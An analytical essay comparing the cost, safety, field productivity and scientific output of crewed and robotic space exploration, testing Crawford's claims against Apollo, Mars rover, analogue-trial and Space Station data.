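None of this results from a crew's physical needs. Congress had ordered the upper stage, and NASA hired a company to build its launch tower before engineers had settled the stage's design. Robotic projects overrun as well. Curiosity missed its 2009 launch date and had to wait until 2011 for Mars to be in position again, which raised its cost by about 56 percent, according to The Planetary Society's *MSL Curiosity costs per fiscal year*. But crewed projects are larger, so their overruns cost more. In a sample of 53 NASA projects that government auditors reviewed, three Artemis projects accounted for almost $7 billion in overruns, nearly half the total.

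A better-run crewed programme would cost less, but probably still far more than a rover. NASA has been spending about $2.6 billion a year on the Space Launch System, almost as much as the $2.7 billion it budgeted for the Perseverance rover over eleven years.

### Crawford's accounts

Crawford accepted that astronauts cost more in total but argued that the gap is smaller than it looks. He took the highest published figure for Apollo, $25 billion in 1960s dollars, and converted it to 2011 dollars using prices from 1966, when spending peaked. The result was about $175 billion, or 70 times the $2.5 billion cost of Curiosity. But Apollo landed at six sites and Curiosity at one, so each Apollo site cost about $29 billion, or about 12 times as much as Curiosity.

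Dividing Apollo's cost by its six landing sites to compare it with Curiosity assumes that each additional rover would cost about as much as the first. That looks fair, because Perseverance, which engineers based on Curiosity's design, still cost about 90 percent as much. But the division favors Apollo by treating all sites as equal. Curiosity had driven about 20 km by early 2019 and was still climbing a mountain, while the first Apollo crew stayed within a short walk of their lander. Crawford also conceded that the comparison strictly holds only for the Moon, and that a human mission to Mars would probably cost more than Apollo.

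Nobody knows how much more a crewed mission would cost. In The Conversation's *Are astronauts worth tens of billions of dollars in extra costs*, former astronaut Steve Swanson estimated the cost of a mission at $100 billion to $500 billion. He used the top figure, which is 200 times Curiosity's cost, and estimated that a crew of four would do at least 500 times as much science. At $100 billion, the mission would cost 40 times as much as Curiosity. He acknowledged a large margin of error, and the figure of 500 is itself a rough guess, so the comparison proves little either way.

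Crawford's more important calculation counts only what science added to Apollo's cost. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and to a first approximation it would have spent the $25 billion even if the astronauts had done no science. Donald Beattie, who had worked on Apollo's science at NASA, had put the added cost at $350 million in 1972 dollars. That paid for the instruments the astronauts left on the Moon, the scientists who worked on the results, a laboratory in Houston to receive the rocks, and the crews' training in geology. Crawford added $37 million for developing the electric car, because its main purpose was exploration. The total of $387 million is about $2.09 billion in 2011 dollars, or 1.2 percent of the cost of Apollo.

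Spread over six landings, Apollo's science cost $348 million per site. In the same dollars, Pathfinder cost $374 million, Spirit and Opportunity $982 million together, and Curiosity $2.5 billion. By this measure, Apollo's science cost less per site than any Mars mission on Crawford's list, even before counting what it produced.

The calculation works best for Apollo 11, which the government would certainly have flown anyway, and is weaker for the later landings. After the United States won the race in July 1969, each further flight was a new choice, and NASA cancelled three planned missions. If science was a main reason for flying Apollo 15, 16 and 17, then some of the cost of those rockets and landers should also count as a cost of science. Beattie's figure also omits the value of the astronauts' hours and of the room in the lander that the instruments and the car took up.

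Crawford also claimed that robotic exploration of Mars was getting steadily more expensive and might soon cost more than science budgets could cover, but the longer record shows no steady rise. His series began with Pathfinder, a deliberately cheap mission. Dreier's figures go back to the two Viking missions of 1975, which cost $7.1 billion in 2020 dollars, more than twice as much as Curiosity. Perseverance, which flew after Crawford wrote, cost slightly less than Curiosity.

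### Which cost to count

Much of the disagreement over value for money comes from one side counting the whole cost and the other counting the added cost. Clements counted the whole cost when he worked out how many rovers the money for a human mission to Mars would buy. Crawford counted the added cost when he advised scientists that they would get more for their money by "piggy-backing" on crewed missions.

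Which of the two sums applies depends on what spending would disappear if the scientists withdrew. A government deciding whether to start a crewed programme for science should count everything, since there would be no programme without the science. If the crew is going anyway, science adds only the cost of the instruments, the training and the extra time. For a decision about one more flight, the cost falls between the two. An earlier inspector general's report put each of the first four Artemis launches at about $4.1 billion. DW lists $2.2 billion of that for the rocket and $570 million for ground equipment, with most of the rest going on the capsule. The billions that NASA had already spent on development don't count, because cancelling a flight would not recover them.

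All three sums apply to the Space Station. The $150 billion already spent can't be recovered. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), a report by the NASA Office of Inspector General, puts the cost of running the station at about $4.1 billion a year, and Congress should use that figure when deciding how long to keep it. NASA requested $261 million for research and technology trials aboard in fiscal 2025, about 6 percent of the yearly cost. A biologist can reasonably compare an experiment on the station with other uses of that $261 million, but anyone who defends the station as a laboratory has to justify the full $4.1 billion.

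Some of the research money also goes to problems that exist only because there is a crew. In 2023 NASA budgeted $266 million for station research to support long human missions, including $151 million to reduce risks to astronauts' health.

The price of a Shuttle flight is ambiguous in the same way. Congress capped it at $380 million for flights to the station, but government auditors found in 2001 that the real cost was closer to $759 million. The Space Review divided the cost of the whole programme by the number of flights and got about $1.4 billion per flight in 2010 dollars. The 2014 total for the station used the auditors' figure. Using the programme average instead would have added tens of billions of dollars for the 37 Shuttle flights.

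Scientists, diplomats and companies can each count only the cost their own use adds to a crewed flight and assume that the other uses justify the rest. Then nobody has to show that the flight itself is worth the money. Each use should be worth at least what it adds, and all the uses together should be worth the whole cost. Crawford's figures don't show whether the second condition is met, because he assumed that governments would fly people for other reasons.

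### Deaths aboard spacecraft

Eighteen people have died on four space missions. Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Three cosmonauts died in June 1971 when Soyuz 11 lost its air while returning from a space station. The other fourteen were the crews of Challenger and Columbia. Another three astronauts, the crew of Apollo 1, died in January 1967 in a capsule fire during a rehearsal on the ground. Some lists also include Michael Adams, who died in November 1967 when his X-15 rocket plane broke up after a flight to the edge of space.

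The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, or about once in every 68 flights. Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, and the record is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about one in 560 to one in 19. Before Challenger, estimates inside NASA had varied even more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 and managers at one in 100,000. The managers' estimate made it seem reasonable to use astronauts for routine deliveries.

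Challenger's last flight was largely a routine delivery. Mindell and colleagues note that its main purpose was to put a tracking and relay satellite into orbit, along with some automated scientific instruments. The crew also included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, who was to teach from space. Launching the satellite fails the first step of the three-part test because a rocket can do it with nobody aboard. Columbia is a harder case because its crew had spent sixteen days on research in orbit, and some of the experiments did need people. But the test treats science as only a secondary aim, so research alone would not have justified risking their lives.

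Accidents also cause delays. The Shuttle fleet stayed on the ground for 32 months after Challenger and nearly 30 after Columbia. In a 2014 report, the inspector general named both accidents among the causes of the station's delays and rising costs. NASA had expected to finish building the station in 2002 for $17.4 billion but finished in 2011.

### What changed after Challenger

In the early 1980s American policy made the Shuttle the main launcher for government satellites. NASA also sold room on it to private companies and planned to retire most of its older, uncrewed rockets. The Challenger accident ended those plans. In August 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites, and a directive that December reserved the Shuttle mainly for cargo that needed a crew or the vehicle's special abilities, with exceptions for national security and foreign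 policy. The Air Force bought new uncrewed rockets for its satellites, and American companies began selling commercial launches.

The change took years. When the Shuttle returned to flight in September 1988, its five astronauts released another tracking satellite of the kind Challenger had carried. Engineers had designed these satellites for the Shuttle's cargo bay, and crews kept launching them until 1995. NASA launched the next generation on uncrewed Atlas rockets, starting in 2000.

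In December 1990, a presidential advisory committee led by Norman Augustine, the head of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, concluded that, in hindsight, NASA had been wrong to risk seven astronauts and about a quarter of its launch capacity to put a communications satellite into orbit. The committee wanted NASA to use the Shuttle only where people were needed and to develop a new uncrewed rocket for the rest. It also warned that the country would probably lose another Shuttle within several years, before the planned space station was complete. Columbia broke up twelve years later, when the station was half built.

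Under the committee's rule, even a small risk to a crew is too much if a machine can do the job as well, because sending people adds danger without any benefit. This holds however much a life is worth. When a crew can contribute something a machine can't, somebody has to decide how much risk that contribution justifies, and the accident record measures only the risk.

The cost records are also one-sided, because they show what governments bought but not what they would have bought instead. The money spent on Artemis would pay for about 27 rovers like Curiosity at $3.9 billion each, but no Congress has offered NASA that exchange. When Apollo spending fell, NASA's whole budget fell with it, and the savings did not simply pass to robotic missions. Cost records alone cannot show whether crewed programmes take money from science or help protect it, because that depends on politics.

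## Timed field trials and expert ratings: how fast people and rovers work

Whether a crew is worth its cost depends on how much more it gets done than a rover. Researchers have estimated this by asking experts and by running analogue studies, in which people and rovers (or stand-ins for rovers) explore the same ground at a place on Earth that resembles the Moon or Mars. They estimate that a crew works from about 10 to about 1,500 times as fast as a rover.

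### A minute against a Martian day

Crawford derived the largest figure from one sentence by Steve Squyres, the chief scientist for Spirit and Opportunity. Squyres wrote in 2005 that a human explorer could do most of what the rovers did in a perfect "sol", or Martian day, "in less than a minute". A Martian day lasts about 1,480 minutes, so Crawford estimated that a human would be about 1,500 times as fast.

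Squyres hadn't timed anything, and Crawford called the remark a qualitative assessment by someone well placed to judge. It carries some weight because Squyres was describing the limits of his own rovers, although he has also argued for sending people to Mars.

The ratio counts the rover's whole day, including the night, when a solar-powered rover does very little. If Opportunity worked for six hours of a sol, the ratio would be about 360. The human minute also leaves out the time an astronaut spends getting into a spacesuit and walking to the rock. Squyres wrote "most things" because some measurements can't be hurried. Opportunity's instrument for identifying iron minerals had to sit against a rock for many hours, and it would have needed just as long in an astronaut's hand. Few sols were perfect, which would raise the ratio, but 1,500 is still better read as a rough upper figure than as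 a measurement.

Much of the speed ratio between people and rovers reflects how often a rover can communicate with Earth. Gross, Briggs and colleagues (2002), in *Advances in Robotic, Human, and Autonomous Systems for Missions of Space Exploration*, explained that rover teams waited about a day for results because relay satellites passed over only occasionally. They thought direct links might cut the wait to tens of minutes by 2020. One exchange a day is still usual, but more frequent exchanges would shrink the ratio even if the rover itself did not improve.

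### Ratings of eighteen skills

Garvin (2004), in *The science behind the vision for U.S. space exploration*, summarised a NASA survey that asked several dozen planetary scientists and engineers to compare people and robots on 18 skills. For each skill, he commented on both and marked a point on a sliding scale between them. Most marks fell on the human side. The table shows some of the clearest cases and whether Garvin thought each skill could be measured objectively.

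| Skill | People | Robots | Who came out ahead | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Creative, limited only by training | Run programmed routines | People | No |
| Decision making | Flexible | Primitive learning | People | No |
| Adaptability | Cope well with new situations | Only partly reprogrammable | People | No |
| Speed | Cover long distances quickly | Slow and steady | People | Yes |
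| Precision | Need much training to repeat an action exactly | Limited only by their design | Robots | Yes |
| Sensory acuity | Sharp eyesight, but other senses are of little use in space | Detect minute changes with the right sensors | Robots | Yes |
| Reliability | Need complex support systems | Reliable, but short-lived | Robots | Yes |
| Expendability | Life is precious | Valuable, but need not return | Robots | No |

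Garvin marked nine of the 18 skills as having no objective measure, including most of those on which people led by the widest margins. So the survey mainly shows that experts think highly of human judgement. Counting the skills on each side would also be misleading, because cognition, decision making, adaptability and versatility overlap, so a person who is good at one gets credit for all four. The ratings aren't always consistent either. The raters favoured people on perception and robots on sensory acuity, though the comments on the two skills are almost identical.

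Some entries are out of date. The raters thought of robots as short-lived, but Crawford noted that the endurance of Spirit and Opportunity had already shifted that entry towards robots. Garvin also had a position to defend, since he worked for NASA and his article made the scientific case for President Bush's new Moon and Mars plan. He argued for a partnership of people and robots, which his table supports better than either one alone.

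### The Haughton trial

In July 2002 a NASA team compared human and robotic exploration in a field test at Haughton crater, on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic. Two geologists worked from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, in a room whose screens could surround them with a panorama of the site, which they had never seen before. They decided what to examine and emailed instructions to a person driving an all-terrain vehicle fitted with cameras and computers. The driver played the part of a rover because the team expected rovers to be able to follow such general instructions by about 2020. Other geologists then explored the same places on foot, some in a prototype spacesuit and some without one.

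The aim was to compare how long each arrangement took to reach the same level of scientific insight. Glass and Briggs (2003), in *Evaluation of Human vs. Teleoperated Robotic Performance in Field Geology Tasks*, wrote that early results implied people would be 10 to 100 times more productive per unit of time than future robots controlled from Earth. Snook, Glass and colleagues (2007) repeated the range in *Integrated analog mission design for planetary exploration with humans and robots*, the chapter that later writers usually cite, but wrote "could be" instead of "will be".

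Three months after the trial, Gross and colleagues reported that nobody had yet compared the scientific insight of the two groups, and they described many problems with the remote work. The cameras typically took a few minutes to deliver an image, which then had to pass through more than twenty points in the network. The coordinates on the maps didn't match those on the aerial photographs, so the driver had trouble finding the next stop. The geologists had no continuous video and lost their bearings whenever the vehicle moved. With grey skies and little practice, they fell back on a rigid plan that was more like a speeded-up Mars mission than fieldwork on foot. Gross and colleagues thought that more effort could produce a much better set-up.

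These problems needlessly slowed the remote geologists and so exaggerated the human lead. The driver had the opposite effect. Crawford wrote that the simulated rover had artificial intelligence that space missions were unlikely to carry before 2015, but its driver was a person, who could steer round boulders and understand a vaguely worded email. No one knows which error was larger. *Planetary Analog Field Operations as a Learning Tool*, a 2020 paper from the Austrian Space Forum, cites the same trial as evidence that people can be "up to 25 times" as productive under certain conditions. That figure fits within the original range, but the result is only a rough guide, since another writer can cite it as 100.

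Crawford argued that the Haughton range was so far below 1,500 because the geologists in California were teleoperating their vehicle, which is faster than sending a rover one set of orders a day. If people are 10 to 100 times as productive as a teleoperated machine, their advantage over a rover on Mars should be larger. This is plausible, but Glass and Briggs distinguished between teleoperation from a nearby habitat or space station and ordinary control from Earth, and they applied the 10 to 100 range to robots controlled from Earth. On that reading, the range already allows for the slower method, and Crawford counted the delay twice.

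The NASA team also had a stake in the result, since four of the five people who wrote the 2007 chapter worked for the agency, which hoped to send crews to Mars. But they reported their failures in detail, and they had set out to learn how people and robots should work together.

### Where remote teams lose time

Later trials are more useful for explaining the gap than for measuring it. In *Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon*, Yingst, Cohen and colleagues (2011) described a NASA-style test called GHOST at a volcanic hill in New Mexico. Two scientists worked from a base camp with only the pictures brought by a field assistant playing the rover. They followed the routine of the Spirit and Opportunity teams, but got their data within five to fifteen minutes, as they might on the Moon. Two other geologists explored the same hill with a hammer and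 a hand lens.

The scientists at base camp were short of time all day, although they rarely had to wait long for data. They chose six stops early and never changed them. They seldom managed to study a whole panorama before they had to pick a route, and they never used some of the pictures they had requested. While they were assembling three images of one boulder to decide where to take a close-up, the walkers finished with it and left.

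The base-camp scientists also nearly missed one of the most interesting things on the hill, the lumps of mantle rock that lava had carried up and left all over the site. The walkers noticed them almost at once, when they went round a boulder and looked at it from every side. The base-camp scientists photographed some of the lumps but took the green grains for minerals that had filled old gas bubbles, and they realised their mistake only after a later stop. One lump, 7 cm across, lay a metre from where they sat, but they had to ignore it because it wasn't on the rover's route.

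Still, the base-camp team worked out the main layers of the hill and the processes that had formed it. The walkers produced a much fuller history but made errors. They wrongly rejected the idea that a mound of sandstone had slid down from the cliffs above, and they probably mistook calcite for gypsum. Yingst and colleagues added that the walkers settled on an overall explanation so quickly that bias might have influenced it. Each team had only two geologists, and the test lasted a day.

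This result counts against the expectation that fast communication will remove the need for astronauts on the Moon. The scientists in New Mexico were limited by how fast they could operate the camera and interpret the pictures, so a shorter delay would have brought them more images that they had no time to interpret. Yingst and colleagues suggested using software to sort the data and choose some targets, and giving a separate group of scientists time to think while others ran the rover.

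Yingst found a similar pattern in Iceland, at a 60-metre outcrop of volcanic and sedimentary layers like those in the crater that Perseverance is exploring. *Identifying Rocks* (2022), in the American Astronomical Society's research digest AAS Nova, reports that the rover-style team could usually tell volcanic material from sedimentary. The people on site were more accurate, gave more detail and could relate the rocks to their surroundings. They did this by following layers sideways along the outcrop and looking at it from both near and far. A rover team could do some of this by spending more time on pictures from several distances.

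The best-known number from these later trials comes from CanMars, a rehearsal of a Mars sample-return mission that the Canadian Space Agency led in the Utah desert in 2015 and 2016. Caudill and colleagues describe it as a close simulation, with a Canadian rover and with instruments, goals and constraints modelled on the mission that became Perseverance. In 2016 a party of geologists spent one day at the site with the same task as the team operating the rover remotely, which was to choose the sample with the most organic carbon, a stand-in for signs of life. Beaty, Hipkin and colleagues (2019) compared the two teams' records in *Geological Evaluation of the MSRAD Field Site by a Human Field Party* and estimated that the geologists at the site were about 50 times as efficient as the remote team.

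The party needed only 15 minutes to establish the basic order of the rock layers. They also found a marker bed that the remote team had missed, a distinctive layer that geologists use to match rocks in different places. Beaty worked at the laboratory that builds NASA's Mars rovers, so a bias against rovers is unlikely to explain the result. But the ground was simple, a gently rolling square 200 metres on a side, and geologists in ordinary clothes can move around and handle rocks more easily than astronauts in spacesuits. Beaty and colleagues thought the exercise supported the walkabout, a method rover teams can also use, in which they survey an area first and then return to the best targets.

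### A rover that chooses its own stops

All these trials compared people with machines that needed human commands. Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, tested Zoë, a solar-powered rover from Carnegie Mellon University that can choose where to go next. Its software kept a map that gave each patch of ground at the field site a probability for each of six possible geological origins, such as an old lake bed or a hot spring. When Zoë measured the minerals at a stop, the software looked up how those minerals can form, adjusted the probabilities and sent the rover towards the spot within 50 metres whose origin was most uncertain.

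Over two seasons in Arizona and Utah, the team ran Zoë both in this way and in the usual way, with five scientists far from the site choosing each step. The scientists took hours to study the data from a stop. At the Utah site, Zoë covered roughly twice as much ground per hour when it directed itself, and the conclusions from both methods moved towards the origins that geologists had already published. The doubling was partly due to the way the methods were compared, since only the human-directed runs included the scientists' thinking time. Applying it to the CanMars factor of 50 would reduce that factor to about 25, if results from two such different trials can be combined at all.

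The faster method could also reach wrong conclusions sooner. In the first season the computer could handle only a limited list of minerals and origins. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the list left out weathering in soil as a source of kaolinite, a clay that Zoë kept finding, so the software kept giving hot water as the cause. Noe Dobrea and colleagues used a much larger list the next year. A geologist could have made the same mistake, but would have had a chance to look around and reconsider.

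In a third arrangement, planetary scientists played astronauts and worked alongside Zoë. In Utah, two of them explored while the rover followed its own route, and they met it at two or three places so that it could analyse what they had collected. They dug trenches and reached outcrops that the rover couldn't. Together, the people and rover got more work done per hour, largely because they explored at the same time. But the same five scientists had already studied the site twice, so Noe Dobrea and colleagues treated this stage as a test of what a follow-up visit adds, not as a race between astronaut and rover. Members of the team had also built the system they were judging, and they measured scientific yield by the rate at which it collected data.

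### From speed to value

Data per hour is a typical measure. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026) notes that most reports on multi-robot field tests count things such as distance driven or area mapped, and leave the gain in knowledge largely unmeasured. Yingst and colleagues declined to score their New Mexico test for this reason, writing that they could count observations but could not reduce the process of discovery to a number. Beaty and colleagues had the same problem in Utah, where the two teams drew different versions of the rock layers and it was hard to judge how far either had succeeded.

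Even a reliable speed ratio would not show whether crewed or robotic missions are better value for money. Crawford argued that human missions like Apollo are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robotic ones at exploration tasks but only 10 to 100 times as expensive. This compares a rate of work with the price of a whole mission, so it leaves out how long each explorer works. The Opportunity rover lasted about 5,100 Martian days. If it worked six hours a day, two astronauts who were each 50 times as fast and spent seven hours a day outside would need about 44 days to match it. They would need more than seven months if they were 10 times as fast and about three weeks if they were 100 times as fast, whereas the Apollo 17 crew stayed on the Moon for three days.

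So a short visit by a fast crew can achieve less than a slow rover that survives for years, and the case for a crew improves the longer it stays. Crawford thought timing tasks was also unfair to astronauts because they have to come home, so they can bring back carefully chosen rocks. No field trial measures what laboratories will learn from those rocks.

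## Counts of publications and samples: how much science each has returned

Counting the papers a mission has led to comes closer to measuring what people learned from it than timing fieldwork does. Crawford argued in 2012 that if crews explore so much better than robots, the difference should appear in the scientific literature, so he searched for it there.

### How Crawford counted

He used the Astrophysics Data System, a catalogue of papers maintained by NASA and the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, and kept only peer-reviewed papers. He compared the six Apollo landings with four groups of robots: the Soviet craft Luna 16, 20 and 24, which brought back soil; the two Lunokhod rovers; the five Surveyors, American landers that preceded Apollo; and the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

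For Apollo, he looked for papers with both "Apollo" and "Moon" in the title or abstract, because a group of asteroids is also called Apollo, and then checked that the papers were about the missions. He searched for the Soviet craft by name. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were harder to search for because their names are ordinary words. He accepted those words only alongside "rover" or the name of a landing area, and also accepted the phrase "Mars Exploration Rover". He compared the results with the rover team's own list of papers and was reassured that he had missed few.

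Apollo had far more papers than any of the other missions. The three Luna missions came second, ahead of the Mars rovers, although they had returned only a third of a kilogram of soil. About forty years after the landings, the Apollo total was still rising at least as fast as the rovers' total, while papers on the Soviet craft and the Surveyors had almost stopped appearing. Crawford concluded that no robotic exploration mission would ever come near Apollo's total.

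His method both undercounts and overcounts papers. The catalogue leaves out some geology journals, especially after about 1995, so it misses more Apollo papers than rover papers. A paper that compares Apollo soil with Luna soil counts for both, and a paper can mention Apollo without depending on it much.

The continuing rise also partly reflects the growth of lunar science as a whole. KTH's *Lev1*, a table of publication statistics from a Swedish technical university, lists 215 papers on the lunar surface for 1990–94 and 839 for 2010–14, with China's count rising from 2 to 174. In those years several countries sent robotic orbiters to map the Moon, and scientists checked the maps against the known chemistry of the Apollo sites. Some of the later Apollo papers therefore probably depended as much on the orbiters as on the astronauts.

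### Papers per day, per site and per dollar

Crawford's main result was that Apollo had produced more than 1,000 times as many papers per day on the surface as Spirit and Opportunity.

Most of that advantage comes from the difference in days spent on the surface. The astronauts spent 12.5 days on the Moon, while the two rovers had spent a combined 5,162 days on Mars by the end of 2011, or 413 times as many. If Apollo had 1,000 times as many papers per day, it had 1,000 ÷ 413, or about 2.4 times, as many papers in total. Crawford also called his result essentially the same as the 1,500 he took from Squyres's remark comparing a minute with a Martian day. Using 1,500, Apollo had about 3.6 times as many papers.

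The table shows what each of these totals implies, given Crawford's costs in 2011 dollars: $982 million for the two rovers, $175 billion for all of Apollo and $2.09 billion for the science added to it.

| Papers per | Apollo's result, with 2.4 times the rovers' papers | Apollo's result, with 3.6 times | Papers Apollo needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day on the surface | 1,000 times the rovers' | 1,500 times | 1/413 of the rovers' total |
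| Landing site (six against two) | 0.8 times | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| Dollar of added science cost | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Dollar of whole cost | 1/74 | 1/49 | 178 times |

The ranking depends on what the counts are divided by. Apollo is far ahead of robotic missions per day but far behind per dollar of total cost. Per site and per dollar of added cost, the two are close enough that a modest error in the count could reverse their order.

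The rovers' lead on whole cost is the most secure result, because it holds even at the upper end of Crawford's "over three orders of magnitude." If he meant almost 10,000 times as many papers per day, Apollo would have had about 24 times as many papers as the rovers, and the rovers would still lead by about seven to one. Counting the rovers' running costs after the first 90 days, which Crawford left out, would narrow the gap only slightly. A crewed Mars expedition would need even more papers than Apollo to match the rovers. In The Atlantic's *Why Space Exploration Is a Job for Humans* (2012), Crawford guessed that it would cost five or ten times as much as Apollo. At that cost, it would need roughly 900 to 1,800 times as many papers as the two rovers.

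Dividing papers by days is also misleading because it penalises a machine that lasts. If both rovers had broken down after their planned 90 days and led to only a quarter as many papers, their combined time on Mars would have been 180 days instead of 5,162. Their papers per day would have been about seven times higher, although scientists would have learned much less. The method also counts each two-person Moon crew as one explorer. Counting the astronauts separately brings their time on the surface to 25 days and halves their lead.

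*The Scientific Legacy of Apollo* (Crawford, 2012) compares Apollo's fieldwork with a week that Crawford and five colleagues spent on a glacier in Iceland in June 2011, working from a mountain hut not much bigger than a lunar lander. In 42 person-days, the Iceland team covered about 10 km on foot and collected about 25 kg of samples. The Apollo astronauts covered 95.5 km and collected 382 kg in 25 person-days, which is about 26 times as much rock per person per day, a difference Crawford found staggering. Human presence can't explain it, because people did the work in both cases. The astronauts had better transport, a detailed plan, support from scientists in Houston and one of the largest budgets any government has ever given to exploration.

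### Rock in the laboratory

Crawford thought Apollo's greatest scientific legacy was its rocks. *Lunar Samples*, a NASA summary of the collection, shows how quickly crews got better at gathering them. Apollo 11 brought back 58 samples weighing 21.5 kg, and Apollo 17 brought back 741 weighing 110.5 kg, far more than any robotic mission has returned.

| Mission | Returned | Where from | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
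| Six Apollo landings | 1969–72 | Near side of the Moon | 382 kg |
| Luna 16, 20 and 24 | 1970–76 | Near side of the Moon | 0.32 kg |
| Chang'e 5 (China) | 2020 | Near side of the Moon | 1.73 kg |
| OSIRIS-REx (NASA) | 2023 | The asteroid Bennu | 0.12 kg |
| Chang'e 6 (China) | 2024 | Far side of the Moon | 1.94 kg |

All the lunar soil and rock that robots have returned weighs about 4 kg, roughly 1 percent of the Apollo haul.

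Scientists can study a returned rock with instruments built long after the mission, whereas a rover can use only the instruments it launched with. Laboratories also need very little of the rock. By 2018 scientists had studied only about 16 percent of the Apollo material, according to Futurism's *Most Of NASA’s Moon Rocks Remain Untouched By Scientists*, because NASA is saving much of it for future generations. In 2022 NASA opened a core that Cernan and Schmitt had sealed on the Moon fifty years earlier, and the scientists involved, including Schmitt, treated it like a sample from a new mission.

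In 2019 researchers reported that a fragment inside an Apollo 14 rock may have come from Earth. According to Scientific American's *Apollo's Bounty*, an impact may have thrown the fragment to the Moon four billion years ago, where the astronaut Alan Shepard later collected it. *The Apollo Sample Suite* reports that scientists had made more than 3,000 requests for samples in just under fifty years. In *Apollo Sample News*, Ryan Zeigler (2026), the NASA curator in charge of the collection, invited another round of requests for 22 May. According to Physics World, more than 5,000 studies of lunar samples have been published.

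Old measurements can yield new results too. The Apollo seismometers recorded moonquakes until NASA switched them off in 1977. In 2011 researchers reanalysed the recordings with modern computing and apparently detected the Moon's core, with a solid centre and a liquid outer layer. Crawford credits such experiments to the generous weight allowance of crewed missions, which left more than 2,100 kg of scientific equipment on the Moon. A government could give a robot the same allowance by paying for a bigger rocket, so this advantage comes from the budget. The ability to set up equipment is a better argument for sending people. NASA's InSight lander put a working seismometer on Mars in 2018, but its heat probe failed to dig itself in, whereas astronauts on the Moon had drilled holes for theirs.

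### Did the rocks need astronauts?

Crawford's best example of the rocks' value is a method for dating landscapes. Older surfaces have more craters. At each landing site, scientists counted the craters per square kilometre and measured the age of the rocks from the decay of their radioactive elements. Plotting crater density against age gives a curve, which they can use to estimate the age of any other part of the Moon by counting its craters. With assumptions about how often things hit other planets, they can extend the method to Mars and Mercury. Crawford told The Atlantic that this is how scientists know that the Martian volcano Olympus Mons last had a major eruption about 400 million years ago. He wrote that this curve alone arguably justified Apollo scientifically.

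A letter in SpaceNews used the same point against the historian Roger Launius, who had written that robots do science at lower cost and arguably more efficiently. The letter described Apollo as the only source of absolute dates for any planet-sized body and said robots were very unlikely to beat astronauts on cost per unit of science. It overlooked the samples returned by three robotic Luna missions, which also contributed to the curve.

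Robots have since improved the curve. Crawford noted in 2012 that Apollo had collected few samples between one and three billion years old, and he listed that gap among the reasons to return to the Moon. Chang'e 5 brought back lava about two billion years old, and Chang'e 6 brought back lava about 2.8 billion years old from the far side, where no person has landed. Crawford had allowed that robots could do some of the work if governments sent them to well-chosen places, as China did with these two missions. Together they returned less than 4 kg of material.

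The amount of rock therefore matters less than the totals suggest. Apollo probably led to a few times as many papers as the Mars rovers, and at most about 24 times as many. The Luna missions led to more papers than the rovers, so Apollo's lead over Luna must be smaller. Yet Apollo returned about 1,200 times as much material as Luna, which means the Soviet robots led to at least fifty times as many papers per gram. This is mostly because scientists learn the most from the first few grams from a new place, and because some papers on Luna soil also dealt with Apollo's.

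Varied samples are harder to collect without people. A Luna craft took what lay within reach of its drill, whereas the astronauts sampled over 2,000 spots. *Sample Curation at a Lunar Outpost*, another NASA paper, describes how they chose samples by eye and by talking to geologists in Houston. On Apollo 15, David Scott and James Irwin spotted a pale rock, later known as the Genesis Rock, that they recognised as a possible piece of the Moon's original crust. Crawford doubted that scientists could have tested theories of the Moon's origin properly without so many different samples. The samples' chemistry, which resembles that of Earth's mantle but lacks easily vaporised elements, led to the idea that the Moon formed from the debris of a giant collision.

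In *NASA's Apollo Moon Rocks Still Thrill Scientists 50 Years Later*, Zeigler says that sampling is "just easier with humans", because engineers may need a year to design a rover that can do one thing. He is right about convenience, but Perseverance has shown that a rover can choose varied rocks if its team has enough time. Since 2021, the rover has drilled and sealed more than two dozen samples on Mars, including one from a mudstone with spots that microbes might have made. Scientists can't determine with the rover's instruments whether microbes made the spots.

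Nobody has a funded plan to fetch the samples. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to return them jointly, but in 2023 an independent review estimated the cost at $8 billion to $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress declined to keep funding the existing programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 to return at least half a kilogram of Martian material from a different place. Crawford agreed that a return vehicle would enormously increase a rover's scientific impact, but he thought the impact of half a kilogram from one place would be small compared with Apollo's.

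He has a point if samples are judged by weight. Returning half a kilogram from Mars for $8 billion to $11 billion would cost $16 million to $22 million a gram, while Apollo's whole cost of $309 billion in 2025 dollars comes to about $0.8 million a gram. But the Moon is much closer than Mars, so a robotic Mars mission should be compared with a crewed one to Mars. Weight is also a poor measure of scientific value, as the Luna samples show, and a few grams of the spotted mudstone might be worth more to a biologist than the entire Apollo collection.

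### The Space Station

The other large body of crewed research comes from the International Space Station. NASA's *Science in Orbit* counts more than 4,000 investigations over 25 years and more than 4,400 publications, 361 of them in 2024. NASA (2026) reports more than 750 investigations in 2025. Output is still growing in at least one part of the programme. The ISS National Lab (2026), which manages the American research that NASA doesn't run for its own purposes, had a record 76 refereed papers in fiscal 2025, bringing its total to nearly 630.

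These publications are expensive. The United States has spent roughly $150 billion on the station, or $34 million for each of the 4,400 publications. The yearly running cost of $4.1 billion comes to about $11 million for each of the 361 publications of 2024, or about $0.7 million counting only NASA's $261 million budget for research and technology trials aboard. All three figures are too low because the publications include work by the other partner countries, which spent their own money.

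The Hubble telescope had produced more than 10,000 papers by 2017. Physics World's *human spaceflight science or spectacle* puts the telescope's original cost at about $1.5 billion and the astronauts' servicing missions at another $3 billion to $4.5 billion, or about half a million dollars a paper in total. This excludes operating costs, but those would have to exceed $300 billion for a Hubble paper to be as expensive as a Station one.

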